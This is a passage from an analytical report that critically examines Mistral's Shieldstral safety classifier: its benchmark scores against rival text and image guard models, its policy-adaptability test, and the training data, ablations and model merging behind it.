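LlavaGuard-7B trails Shieldstral by 28 points on VLGuard and 18 on UnsafeBench, but leads by nine on its own developers' test. The images in that test come from the same collection as LlavaGuard's training images and were labeled under the same guidelines. As with the text sets, a test can resemble a model's training data even when its items were held out of training.

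The figures in Helff and colleagues show how large the benefit can be. They report precision and recall, from which F1 follows.

| Model | Trained on LlavaGuard data | F1 on the full LlavaGuard test |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | Yes | 89.6 |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Yes | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 66.2 |
| Llava-OneVision-7B | No | 42.0 |

Training turned the general model Llava-OneVision-7B into LlavaGuard-7B and more than doubled its F1. Even the LlavaGuard version with half a billion parameters, a sixth of Shieldstral's nominal size, scores 21 points higher than GPT-4o. Some of this gain is general skill at judging images, because LlavaGuard-7B also beats LlamaGuard-4 on the other two sets in Mistral's tests. But familiarity with the source explains why LlavaGuard-7B's ranking changes so much from set to set.

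Qu and colleagues trained three classifiers on 80% of their UnsafeBench data and tested them on the remaining 20%. A set of simple classifiers on top of CLIP, an older and much smaller image model, scored 85.9%. A fine-tuned version of the general model LLaVA scored 84.4%. A method that only adjusts the text prompts that CLIP compares with each image scored 68.7%. GPT-4V scored 71.7% with no such training, so training on a benchmark's own data doesn't guarantee a lead. Shieldstral's 81.8% is about ten points above GPT-4V but below the two best classifiers trained on UnsafeBench.

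Shieldstral leads Mistral's comparison on UnsafeBench but may not hold the record. This is uncertain because Mistral's 2,037 images may differ from Qu and colleagues' test portion, which should hold about 2,029. The better of the two CLIP classifiers would be a poor choice for most operators, because its average fell to 75.2% on five other image datasets, and it scored only 36.5% on SMID. The fine-tuned LLaVA model did better, with an average of 83.6%.

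All three image sets have a training portion, and Mistral doesn't say whether it used any of them. Training on VLGuard and UnsafeBench but not LlavaGuard could explain why Shieldstral has large leads on only the first two, but SafeAtlas Guard-8B, whose developers used none of the benchmarks' training sets, shows much the same contrast, with 94.1% on VLGuard and 71.7% on LlavaGuard. VLGuard is probably an easier test. GPT-4V also scored only 53.2% on SMID, a main source of the LlavaGuard images, under SMID's own labels.

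The UnsafeBench result is harder to explain unless the model had some familiarity with the benchmark's categories or images. Mistral generated its image questions from a list of 14 harm types covering sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity, while UnsafeBench also counts political images and spam as unsafe. Mistral may have described these additional categories to the model in the Instruct field, or its training data may have included images from the same source as UnsafeBench.

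Mistral also doesn't separate the results for real and AI-generated images. Qu and colleagues found that filters trained only on real photographs tended to miss unsafe pictures in an artistic style or a grid layout, both common among AI-generated images. A company that wants to check an image generator's output can't tell from the 81.8% whether Shieldstral has this weakness.

### Classifiers that Mistral did not test

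Mistral's comparison omits several image classifiers from the study by Wang and colleagues. The table shows these classifiers' scores on the two test sets that both groups used.

| Model | VLGuard | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard-4B | 95.5 | 69.7 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 94.1 | 71.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 89.8 | 67.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 89.1 | 66.5 |
| LLaVAShield-7B | 88.2 | 58.6 |
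| ProGuard-3B | 80.4 | 67.4 |
| ProGuard-7B | 77.8 | 70.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-7B | 45.3 | 57.7 |

None of these models reaches Shieldstral's 97.7% on VLGuard or its 72.0% on LlavaGuard. SafeAtlas Guard-8B comes closest overall, averaging 82.9% on the two sets, compared with 84.9% for Shieldstral and 80.1% for OmniGuard. Mistral could hardly have included in its comparison a model that appeared in the same month, but GuardReasoner-VL dates from 2025 and would have been a natural choice. It scores slightly higher than OmniGuard on VLGuard.

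Both studies report F1 for unsafe content, but they may have tested different tasks. Wang and colleagues describe their VLGuard test as judging the user's request in the context of the image. If they included the unsafe instructions paired with safe images, their test is harder than one that judges only the images. This would explain why LlavaGuard-7B scored 36.7% in their tests and 69.5% in Mistral's, since a classifier that relies mainly on the image would miss most of the unsafe instructions. In that case, SafeAtlas Guard's 95.5% could be more impressive than Shieldstral's 97.7%.

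The thresholds also differ. Wang and colleagues used validation data to set a separate threshold for each test, which helps their own models, while Mistral kept Shieldstral at 0.5 throughout. On the LlavaGuard test, Wang and colleagues gave every classifier the image alone, and LlavaGuard-7B scored 75.6%, compared with 81.4% in Mistral's test and 89.6% in the original paper. Missing images, different model versions and the handling of policy exceptions could each contribute to these differences. Because the same model's score varies by 14 points on nominally the same test, a two-point lead across studies is too small to show which classifier is best.

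### A rerun on images with questions and answers

In November 2026, He and colleagues ran Shieldstral themselves on two collections that Mistral had not used, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, which both contain questions about images and answers to them. They also introduce a rival classifier, JudiAct, so they have an interest in the outcome.

| Model | BeaverTails-V answers | SPA-VL requests | SPA-VL answers | Mean |
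|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 79.1 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 78.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B | 64.4 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 73.7 |
| JudiAct | 79.7 | 68.4 | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| Shieldstral-3B | 76.5 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 70.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 50.9 | 83.5 | 71.3 | 68.5 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 49.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 53.7 |

Shieldstral scores far higher than LlamaGuard-4 but eight points lower than SafeAtlas Guard-8B. On SPA-VL requests, it trails a GuardReasoner model of the same nominal size by 16 points. These tests depend much more than Mistral's on how the text and image relate.

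The test setup appears sound. On the text-only WildGuardTest, He and colleagues measured 88.8% for Shieldstral on prompts and 79.8% on responses, both within a point of Mistral's figures. Their image-test scores for SafeAtlas Guard-8B, GuardReasoner-VL-7B and LlamaGuard-4 are also within two points of those from Wang and colleagues. However, SafeAtlas Guard has some advantage because its developers used validation data from both BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL to calibrate their training labels.

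He and colleagues also placed each classifier in front of a chatbot, Qwen3-VL-4B, and had another language model grade the answers users would receive. Shieldstral raised the share of safe answers on VLSBench, where the danger is visible mainly in the image, from 58.6% to 75.8%. On MSSBench, which pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene, accuracy rose only from 57.3% without a classifier to 57.7% with Shieldstral, compared with 64.7% with JudiAct.

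SIUO pairs images and requests that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. With Shieldstral placed before the chatbot, the share of answers that were both safe and useful fell from 47.3% to 43.1%. The test has only 167 items, so the drop could be noise, but the result is no evidence that Shieldstral helps with this kind of harm. Every other classifier that He and colleagues tested this way, including JudiAct, also scored below the unprotected chatbot.

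## Results on policies absent from training

The public test sets mostly cover kinds of harm that Shieldstral's training data also covers, so good scores on them don't show that the model will follow an operator's new rule. Mistral's evidence that it will is the text-only adaptability test described in *Shieldstral*.

### How Mistral built the test

Mistral began by writing a new taxonomy by hand, with 12 broad classes, 26 subclasses and 52 fine categories. Every subclass contains exactly two closely related fine categories, called siblings. For example, direct violence, a subclass of physical harm, contains physical violence and kidnapping. Siblings differ in the type of harm, not its severity, and Mistral defined them so that they would not overlap.

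Each of the 90 entries in the tree has a fixed question, with separate versions for prompts and responses. For physical violence, the version for prompts is "Does this message contain physical violence or assault?" Fixed questions make the test repeatable, but each model's score depends on how well that wording suits it.

A language model wrote the texts in pairs. It received a harmless text, a target category and a sibling category, and rewrote the text twice so that each version violated only one of the two categories. In Mistral's example, the original text is a question about whether people can control gravity with their minds. One rewrite describes physical violence and the other describes a kidnapping. The classifier is asked whether each rewrite describes deliberate physical harm. The correct answer is "yes" for the violent text and "no" for the kidnapping, although both are unsafe.

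A second language model then checked that each text had the right label and that the fixed questions could be answered from it. Mistral discarded the texts that failed. The language models used for writing and checking, and the starting texts, all differed from those used to make the training data.

### The scores

The Decoder gives the F1 scores of the three best models.

| Model | F1 (%) | Reasons before answering |
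|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 94.1 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 91.8 | Yes |
| Shieldstral-3B | 91.3 | No |

A model's F1 equals its share of correct answers if half the texts violate the policy and the model's misses and false alarms are equally common. Shieldstral would then get 8.7% of the texts wrong and OpenAI's model 5.9%, or about one and a half times as many mistakes for Shieldstral. Mistral's claim about models up to seven times Shieldstral's size also covers policy adaptability, but the only model of that size beat Shieldstral here.

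F1 also doesn't measure how often a model gets both texts of a pair right. Under the same assumptions, Shieldstral does so for 82.6% to 91.3% of pairs, depending on whether its mistakes fall in different pairs or the same ones. For OpenAI's model, the range is 88.2% to 94.1%.

Mistral doesn't report the total number of texts, though it notes that one subclass, crimes against physical property, has only one. Under the sampling error formula used earlier, the 2.8-point gap between OpenAI's model and Shieldstral exceeds its margin of error if the test has at least about 360 violating texts, which is only four per question. The 0.5-point gap between Nemotron and Shieldstral would need about 13,000 to exceed its margin. OpenAI's lead is therefore probably real, while Nemotron and Shieldstral are effectively tied.

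Mistral attributes OpenAI's lead to the model's size, its reasoning and the policy prompts that Mistral supplied for each category. Size is the weakest explanation, because OpenAI's model uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, roughly as many as Shieldstral. The policy prompts could matter a lot. In Mistral's example, Shieldstral gets a one-sentence question and a generic instruction to check whether the document matches it. A policy that stated whether kidnapping counts as physical harm would settle that example. Operators can put such a definition in Shieldstral's Instruct field, which might close part of the gap without changing the model.

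### Why fixed taxonomies do badly here

A classifier that separates safe from unsafe content perfectly but ignores the question would flag both texts in every pair, and half of those flags would be wrong. Its recall would be 100%, its precision 50%, and its F1 66.7%.

A less sensitive classifier of this kind does even worse. If it flags a share r of all harmful texts, whatever the question, its precision is still 50% and its recall is r:

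F1 = 2 × 0.5 × r / (0.5 + r) = r / (0.5 + r)

With r at 0.8, F1 is 61.5%. Becoming better at recognising harm can't raise the score above two thirds.

The exact ceiling depends on which texts remained after the check. Mistral made a validation set in a similar way for its training experiments. A version of the model without safety training never answered "yes" on that set and got 37.8% of the items right, so about 62% of them must be violations. With that mix, flagging everything gives an F1 score of about 77%.

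WildGuard and similar models therefore score low because they don't follow the question, not because they recognise harm poorly. Some fixed-taxonomy classifiers also return a harm category, which could help separate violence from fraud but probably not violence from kidnapping. Mistral doesn't say whether it used those categories in scoring.

Adding a policy to the prompt doesn't necessarily help a classifier apply it. According to *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another policy-adaptive classifier, models trained on a fixed taxonomy often learn to match surface patterns in the content to fixed labels. Their verdicts may then stay the same when the policy changes.

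ShieldGemma-9B's results show how much it matters whether a model can accept a question. Its average on the public text tests is the lowest of the ten models, at 54.7% according to The Decoder. But Mistral lists it as policy-adaptive, and in the category-level results it comes close to the three leaders and beats Shieldstral in many fine-grained categories. Google trained it on only four types of harm, so unfamiliar categories can't be very difficult for a model that accepts a question.

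### How new the policies are

According to Mistral, no fine-grained category in the test maps one-to-one to a training category, so a model can't score well by memorising training labels. The table gives some of Mistral's examples.

| Subject | Training categories | Test categories |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Guns and Illegal Weapons; Indiscriminate Weapons | Conventional Weapons; WMDs |
| Sexual content | Sexual Content; Sexual Explicit; Sex Crimes | Pornography; Erotic Content; Sexual Assault; Sexual Harassment |
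| Privacy | Privacy Violation; Personal Information Related | PII Disclosure; Doxxing; Trade Secrets; Identity Theft |

Some of these policies are new in substance, such as trade secrets, which go beyond what most people would call personal information. Others overlap with the training categories. A model that has learned to recognise "indiscriminate weapons" has little more to learn about weapons of mass destruction, and both taxonomies have a category named "Hate Speech".

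Mistral counts 10 of the 12 broad classes in the test as having counterparts in training, but its own comparison of the two taxonomies shows counterparts for all 12. The training class for criminal activity corresponds to both property crime and cybercrime, which brings the count to 11, and the comparison lists the last class, drug crimes, under the same training class. Any entirely new policies must therefore be fine categories within broad classes that training covered.

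Operators may want rules much further from the training data. Mistral's developer guide uses financial advice as an example of a custom policy. None of the 52 categories resembles it, because they all describe kinds of harm and financial advice is usually harmless. The games company that accepts sword fights but might want to block torture needs a rule that separates degrees of violence, but Mistral deliberately avoided siblings that differ in severity.

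### Texts written by language models

Mistral used the same contrastive method to create the test and part of the training data. A language model rewrote harmless text to violate one category while avoiding its sibling category. For training, Mistral paired one rewritten text with two questions, one about a category it violates and one about a category it doesn't. For the test, it paired one question with two rewritten texts. Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 4.4 million generated samples and credits them with much of the model's adaptability.

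The other models presumably had no such training, so the test probably favours Shieldstral, even though Mistral changed the language models and the starting texts. This makes Shieldstral's 91.3% less impressive and the scores of the two models ahead of it more so.

Mistral's writing instructions also make the pairs easier to separate, because the model that wrote the non-violating text had to leave out every term related to the target category. In the example, the kidnapping text should contain no words about assault or injury, so a program that only searched for such words might get many pairs right. But kidnappings often involve force, and a real message can describe both.

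The automatic check probably removed difficult cases more often than easy ones, since it discarded texts whose labels didn't match the checking model's output. Mistral doesn't report how many texts the check discarded or whether people reviewed the rest.

Both texts in a pair are harmful, so the test doesn't measure how the classifier handles harmless messages. An operator can't infer from an F1 of 91.3% how often the classifier would block ordinary users under a newly written policy.

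### Company rules in DynaBench

*DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a policy-adaptive classifier and DynaBench, a test of custom rules that goes beyond the usual safety topics. The researchers worked with industry partners to choose 12 kinds of business impact and 16 ways in which an assistant can fail. They combined these into policies, then used language models to help write dialogues that follow or break each policy. The test has 543 dialogues. Its policies contain 1 to 91 rules, averaging 13.8, and none of the rules appears in DynaBench's training portion.

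*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a range of models on DynaBench and on its own test, AdaptiveSafety. AdaptiveSafety has 1,000 records, mostly of AI agents carrying out tasks, and its policies contain up to 100 rules. Some records appear with an altered policy that changes the correct verdict.

| Model | DynaBench, F1 (%) | AdaptiveSafety, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
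| Jev | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 77.3 | 67.0 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 4.4 | 38.9 |

Qwen3Guard received each policy as context but kept its fixed taxonomy. On DynaBench, it flagged only 6 of the 267 violating dialogues (2.25% recall) and raised no false alarms, because breaking a company's rule is usually not harmful in Qwen3Guard's sense. On Mistral's test, a fixed taxonomy instead leads a classifier to flag too much, because every text is harmful. Flagging every DynaBench dialogue would score 65.9%.

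DynaBench also appears to be harder than Mistral's test. GPT-5.2 missed a quarter of the 267 violations. DynaGuard-8B caught 184 and wrongly flagged 25 of the 276 compliant dialogues. In DynaBench, a model has to find the relevant rule in a long policy and follow a conversation of up to 13 turns, whereas in Mistral's test it gets one short question at a time.

The table also shows how much a model can gain from a test built by its own developers. DynaGuard-8B is four points behind GPT-5.2 on DynaBench but nearly 13 behind on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard-8B is nine points ahead of GPT-5.2 on AdaptiveSafety but five behind on DynaBench. *LPG* (2026), which presents another rival classifier, warns that DynaGuard probably overfits to DynaBench because it trained on DynaBench data. Keeping the test rules out of training evidently doesn't remove the advantage of a familiar format and style, and Shieldstral's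 91.3% may reflect the same advantage.

Feng and colleagues did not test Shieldstral. Of the models they compared, Jev works most like Shieldstral. It is a hosted model that returns a probability for each rule, and they counted a dialogue as a violation if any rule's probability was at least 0.5. Jev had the highest accuracy on DynaBench, 83.6%, so judging rules one at a time can work well on long policies.

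It does require very few false alarms per rule. An operator with 14 rules would make 14 separate calls to Shieldstral. If each call wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time, independently of the others, the share of compliant dialogues with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25

or about a quarter. Jev wrongly flagged only 14 of the 276 compliant dialogues, or 5%. Mistral's results don't show whether Shieldstral could do the same.

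### Changing the policy for the same image

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, an image test in which the picture stays the same and the policy changes. It has 2,000 items based on 265 images, 262 of which are acceptable under some policies but not others. For example, a medical photograph that shows nudity passes under a policy for medical education but fails under one for family products.

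To make the labels, three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a verdict under each policy. People who judged items without seeing the labels reached the same verdict 88% to 90% of the time.

Song and colleagues report F1 and a paired score, which gives credit only when a model correctly handles a change of policy for the same image. Half the items use the kinds of policy they used to train their own PolicyShiftGuard models, and the other half use policies held out from that training.

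| Model | F1, familiar policies (%) | F1, held-out policies (%) | Paired score, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 | 54.7 | 3.2 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 29.2 | 9.9 | 1.6 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a respectable F1 but a paired score near zero. It rarely changes its answer correctly when the policy changes, and its F1 comes mostly from flagging images whatever the policy. Mistral's adaptability test keeps the question fixed and varies the text, so it doesn't directly measure whether Shieldstral would reverse a verdict on the same content when the policy changes.

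The held-out policies are a better test of how a model handles new policies than Mistral's reorganised taxonomy. PolicyShiftGuard-3B, nominally the same size as Shieldstral, loses 38 F1 points on them, and the 7-billion-parameter version loses 20. GPT-5.4 scores the same on both halves and Gemini scores higher on the held-out half, so those items aren't harder in general. Training a small model to follow policies can evidently leave it much weaker on policies it has not seen. Mistral could check for this in Shieldstral by scoring familiar and unfamiliar categories separately on texts written in the same way.

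Song and colleagues' PolicyShiftBench comparison, published in July 2026, doesn't include Shieldstral, which appeared a month later. The most similar image test Mistral reports is LlavaGuard, where policy exceptions reverse the label on some images. Mistral gives an overall score of 72.0% but no separate figure for the exceptions, so its results don't directly test its claim that operators can write new policies for images.

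## Experiments on the training recipe

Mistral credits Shieldstral's results to its training data and says in its announcement that a small model can beat much larger ones "if the data is right". The paper *Shieldstral* describes how Mistral put together 54.1 million training samples and reports several ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of a training recipe to measure its effect. In one, adding generated text raised F1 by 23.3 points to 84.4%, but that score is only about seven points above a simple baseline that Mistral leaves out.

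### What the 54.1 million samples are

| Kind of sample | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text from public datasets | 45.2 million | 84% |
| Text generated by a language model | 4.4 million | 8% |
| Images, some with text | 4.5 million | 8% |

Each sample pairs one piece of content with one yes-or-no question and its answer, so a single text can produce many samples. If a message threatens children, Mistral can ask whether it is unsafe, whether it promotes violence, and whether it promotes violence towards children, and all three answers are "yes". It can also ask about harms the message doesn't contain, where the answer is "no". This produces more "no" samples than "yes" samples, so Mistral copied the "yes" samples and reworded the instruction and question in each copy. The number of distinct texts is therefore well below 54.1 million, but Mistral doesn't report it.

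This makes the amount of data hard to compare with other classifiers'. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that the games company Roblox trained on 384,233 examples, and lists 86,759 training examples for WildGuard. Mistral's total is about 140 times Roblox's, but an unknown part of that difference is repetition.

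### One question format for every dataset

Publicly available safety datasets use different categories, label formats and standards. Mistral wrote a separate program to convert each dataset's labels into the Instruct, Query and Document fields that Shieldstral uses. A language model then paraphrased the instructions so that the classifier wouldn't depend on one wording. Mistral also varied how it marked the user's and assistant's parts of a conversation.

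These conversions also set the level of strictness specified in the Instruct field, from strict for jailbreaks and images to lenient for response quality and dialogue. If one dataset labels a mild insult as harmful and another labels it as harmless, different instructions can teach the model that the answer depends on the standard, where identical instructions would give it contradictory answers to the same question. The model might also learn to recognise each dataset from its typical instructions, which would help on test sets from the same source but not on an operator's own content.

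The contrastive questions pair one text with both a harm it contains and a harm it lacks, which stops the model from answering "yes" whenever a text is harmful. But they depend on complete labels. If annotators marked a message as harassment but overlooked a threat in it, a question about threats would have the wrong answer. Mistral used an open-source language model to check the labels for each category as well as for overall harm, which probably removed some of these errors. Mistral acknowledges in its model card that some bias and label noise remain.

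Shieldstral may also have been trained on some of its test prompts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 219 of the 1,964 rows in Aegis 2.0's test portion share a prompt with its training portion. Another 36 test rows have redacted prompts. Mistral's count of 1,928 test samples matches the total without the redacted rows, so its test probably includes the 219 duplicates. If Mistral also trained on the released training portion without removing the duplicates, about 11% of the test prompts were in Shieldstral's training data, despite Mistral's statement that it held out all evaluation samples.

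### Generated text and images

In the generated training data, each rewritten text is paired with one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". Mistral took the categories from 11 existing taxonomies, which it combined into a tree with 11 broad classes and 73 fine categories.

A text that violates a specific category also violates the broader categories above it, so Mistral added a "yes" question for each broader category. A rewrite at the lowest of the three levels therefore gives three "yes" samples and one "no". The ablation results below suggest that this may have made the model too inclined to answer "yes".

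Mistral couldn't generate unsafe images in the same way. It added ordinary image-classification and object-detection datasets for safe images, and had a language model write about 2,000 question wordings. About 30% of these reverse the question, such as whether an image is safe from violence. A separate vision-language model scored how well each question and label fitted the image, and Mistral dropped the poor matches. It filtered violations less strictly because they were rare.

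### What each stage added

Mistral trained one version of Ministral-3B, its general-purpose language model, on public data and another on both public and generated data. It compared them on a validation set, which is used to choose between versions of a model during development. This set uses the categories of the adaptability test, but its texts come from the same language models that produced the generated training data.

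| Version | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B without safety training | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on public data | 62.7 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Trained on public and generated data | 77.6 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |

The untrained model never answers "yes", so it detects no violations and its F1 is 0. This is a very low starting point, because a classifier that always answered "yes" would score far higher without being any better at telling violations from safe content.

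Since the untrained model was right on 37.8% of the items, the other 62.2% are violations, and always answering "yes" would score

F1 = 2 × 0.622 × 1 / (0.622 + 1) ≈ 0.767

or about 77%. (The rows for the two trained versions imply a slightly higher share of violations, about 64%, which would give 78%. The difference is too large to come from rounding, and Mistral doesn't explain it.)

The version trained on public data scores about 16 points below this baseline, and the version with generated data scores about seven points above it. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein et al., 2022) recommends comparing any classifier with the best method that ignores the content, and calls losing to it "a major warning sign". The version trained on public data misses more than half of the violations, but more than 90% of its "yes" answers are correct, so its low score doesn't mean that it learned nothing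 from that data.

The threshold of 0.5 is partly responsible. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that F1, so it is never above 0.5. A threshold of zero flags everything, so the public-data version could reach at least 77% by changing its threshold, and perhaps more with a threshold between zero and 0.5. Its scores also appear to be poorly calibrated on this set. About half of the items it passed were violations, which could happen with calibrated scores only if nearly all of those items scored just under 0.5.

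The model may have become better at telling violations from other texts, but it also answers "yes" much more often, so the reported gain of 23.3 points combines both changes. The next table separates missed violations from false alarms. It assumes 1,000 items, 637 of them violations, the share implied by the rows for the trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of violations and the share of non-violations that a model classifies correctly, so any method that ignores the content scores 50%. The merged version is the final model.

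| Version | Violations missed, of 637 | Non-violations flagged, of 363 | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0 | 363 | 50 |
| Public data | 344 | 30 | 69 |
| Public and generated data | 32 | 192 | 71 |
| Merged version | 91 | 47 | 86 |

The generated data was meant to teach the model to distinguish similar categories, but the version trained on it wrongly flags about half of the non-violating texts, compared with 8% for the public-data version. Balanced accuracy rises by only about two points, so the gain of 23.3 points overstates how much better the model became at applying a new policy. The generated data may have helped more than the two-point rise suggests, because balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold.

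The Decoder reports that Mistral's researchers think the generated data is the main reason the model can adapt to new rules. Mistral could test this by comparing the two versions, either with each at its best threshold or with a measure that covers all thresholds. Alderete and colleagues use a measure of the second kind, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

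### Merging three versions

The final model merges the weights of three versions, with coefficients of 0.6 for the one trained on public and generated data, 0.3 for the one trained on public data, and 0.1 for Ministral-3B-Instruct, a version of the base model trained to follow instructions. Merging needs no further training and leaves a single model of the original size. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) had reported improvements from merging guard models.

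Mistral merged the models two at a time using spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. It treats the weights of two models as vectors a and b and moves a fraction t of the way along the arc between them:

SLERP(a, b, t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] × a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] × b

Here θ is the angle between the vectors. When θ is small, the result is close to an ordinary weighted average. For example, at θ = 10° and t = 0.5, the formula multiplies each vector by 0.502 instead of 0.5.

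| Version | Aegis 2.0 validation, F1 (%) | Fine categories: precision (%) | Fine categories: recall (%) | Fine categories: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 88.5 | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| 0.9 public data + 0.1 Instruct | 88.5 | 91.5 | 50.7 | 65.3 |
| Public and generated data | 87.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| 0.9 public and generated data + 0.1 Instruct | 87.4 | 75.9 | 95.7 | 84.6 |
| Final merge of all three | 88.0 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

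On the fine categories, the final merge scores 4.3 F1 points higher than the version trained on public and generated data. Its precision is 16 points higher and its recall about nine points lower. In the calculation for 1,000 items, false alarms fall from 192 to 47 while misses rise from 32 to 91. Merging may therefore have helped more with telling similar policies apart than its F1 gain suggests. But a higher threshold would also have reduced the unmerged version's false alarms, and Mistral doesn't report how that would compare.

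Performance on familiar content drops only slightly. F1 on Aegis 2.0 is 88.5% for the version trained on public data alone, falls to 87.1% when the generated data is added, and rises to 88.0% after merging. These differences may be noise, since they are all smaller than the margin of error. The validation portion has 1,445 rows, which gives a margin on the difference between two versions of about 2.4 points if their errors are unrelated, or 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

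Mistral also argues that the Instruct model passes on its general ability to follow instructions. Merging it with the version trained on public data raises F1 on the fine categories by 4.2 points, but merging it with the version also trained on generated data raises F1 by only 0.2. Mistral doesn't report a merge of the two safety-trained versions without the Instruct model, so the Instruct model's contribution to the final result is unknown.

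Mistral chose the merge using these same validation sets, which usually inflates the winner's score slightly. But the final model also scored 91.3% on the separate adaptability test, so there is no sign that its 88.7% was luck.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Mistral trained Shieldstral's language-model part with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

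W′ = W + c × B × A

where c is a fixed scaling factor. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning changed about 50 times as many parameters.

Using the public and generated data, Mistral got an F1 of 87.1% with LoRA and 87.8% with full fine-tuning on Aegis 2.0 validation. On the fine categories, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning scored 83.9%. Mistral concluded that there was no significant difference and chose LoRA because it takes fewer resources. The choice is sensible, but Mistral reports no repeated runs or significance test, so a real difference of a point or so remains possible.

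Alderete and colleagues' comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning shows how much the training settings matter. They trained 400-million-parameter encoder and decoder models on Aegis 2.0 prompts, with up to 15 runs per setting. At conventional learning rates (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights), full fine-tuning scored 2.1 to 2.8 points higher than LoRA in balanced accuracy when the models learned from labels alone. They then tuned the encoder's learning rate for each method in the same way. LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which passed an equivalence test they had set in advance. They did not repeat the tuning for the decoder, the type of model Shieldstral uses.

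Repeated runs of the same setting had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.0 points. Shieldstral's results may vary less because it is larger and had far more training data, but a half-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that either method is better.

### What the experiments leave open

Mistral did not train a larger or smaller model on the same data. The ablations can therefore show that data affects the result, but not that it matters more than size. Training the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model on the same samples would test this. If it scored about the same, Mistral's explanation would be much more convincing. Comparing Shieldstral with rival classifiers can't settle the question because the rivals differ from it in data, base model and training method as well as size.

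Mistral reports no ablation of the image data. It presents the image results as evidence that its data method works on images too, but doesn't show how much of the performance comes from the base model's existing vision ability, the ordinary photographs, the reverse questions or the filtering. It also gives no separate results for the strictness instructions, the contrastive questions on public data or the label check.

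Another weakness is that the same language models wrote the validation set and the generated training data. *RoSE* (2025) reports that generated text carries a recognisable signature of the model that wrote it, and therefore proposes testing classifiers on text from other models. Unlike the public-data version, the version trained on generated data was trained on text in the same style as the validation set, so familiarity could explain part of the gain. The adaptability test uses different language models, but Mistral reports only the final model's score on it. Running the public-data version on that test would be a simple and useful check.

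Nandwana and colleagues offer better evidence that generated data can help. They tested Roblox's classifier on 2,872 conversations labelled by policy experts, 69% of which violate no rule. The classifier scored an F1 of 79.6% with generated training data and 20.3% without it. Flagging every conversation would score 47.4%, so flagging more conversations can't by itself explain the gain. However, the generated data covered Roblox's own rules, so the result shows that such data can teach a known policy but leaves open whether it helps with policies absent from training.

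Mistral also trained Shieldstral to produce only a one-word verdict. When Alderete and colleagues trained their decoder with LoRA to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict, balanced accuracy on Aegis 2.0 rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the false alarm rate fell from 66.0% to 29.1%. A classifier trained this way could still stop after the verdict, so users would not have to wait for the reason. Shieldstral might not benefit, though, since Nandwana and colleagues got mixed results from training on written reasoning. Without that training, their classifier scored 2.7 points higher on Roblox's own test but 4.4 points lower on the Aegis 2.0 responses.

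## Measurements by outside groups

Mistral ran nearly all the tests of Shieldstral described so far. The main exception is the rerun by He and colleagues, whose WildGuardTest scores came within a point of Mistral's. In September 2026, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin made a much broader check in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, comparing Shieldstral with 34 other safety classifiers. They work at HiveTraceLab, which made four of the 35 and so has an interest in the ranking. The newest of the four, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, covers Russian and English and has 0.6 billion parameters.

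### How HiveTraceLab compared 35 classifiers

The comparison uses 44 text datasets in 19 groups. Sixteen of the groups are public. HiveTraceLab built the other three and used them while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Each model ran once, with its published prompt format and settings, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the differences between models. HiveTraceLab doesn't publish its evaluation code or the policy question it gave Shieldstral.

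GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which tied with Shieldstral in Mistral's text tests, is not among the 35 models compared. The comparison also leaves out images and custom policies, so it covers only part of what Mistral reported.

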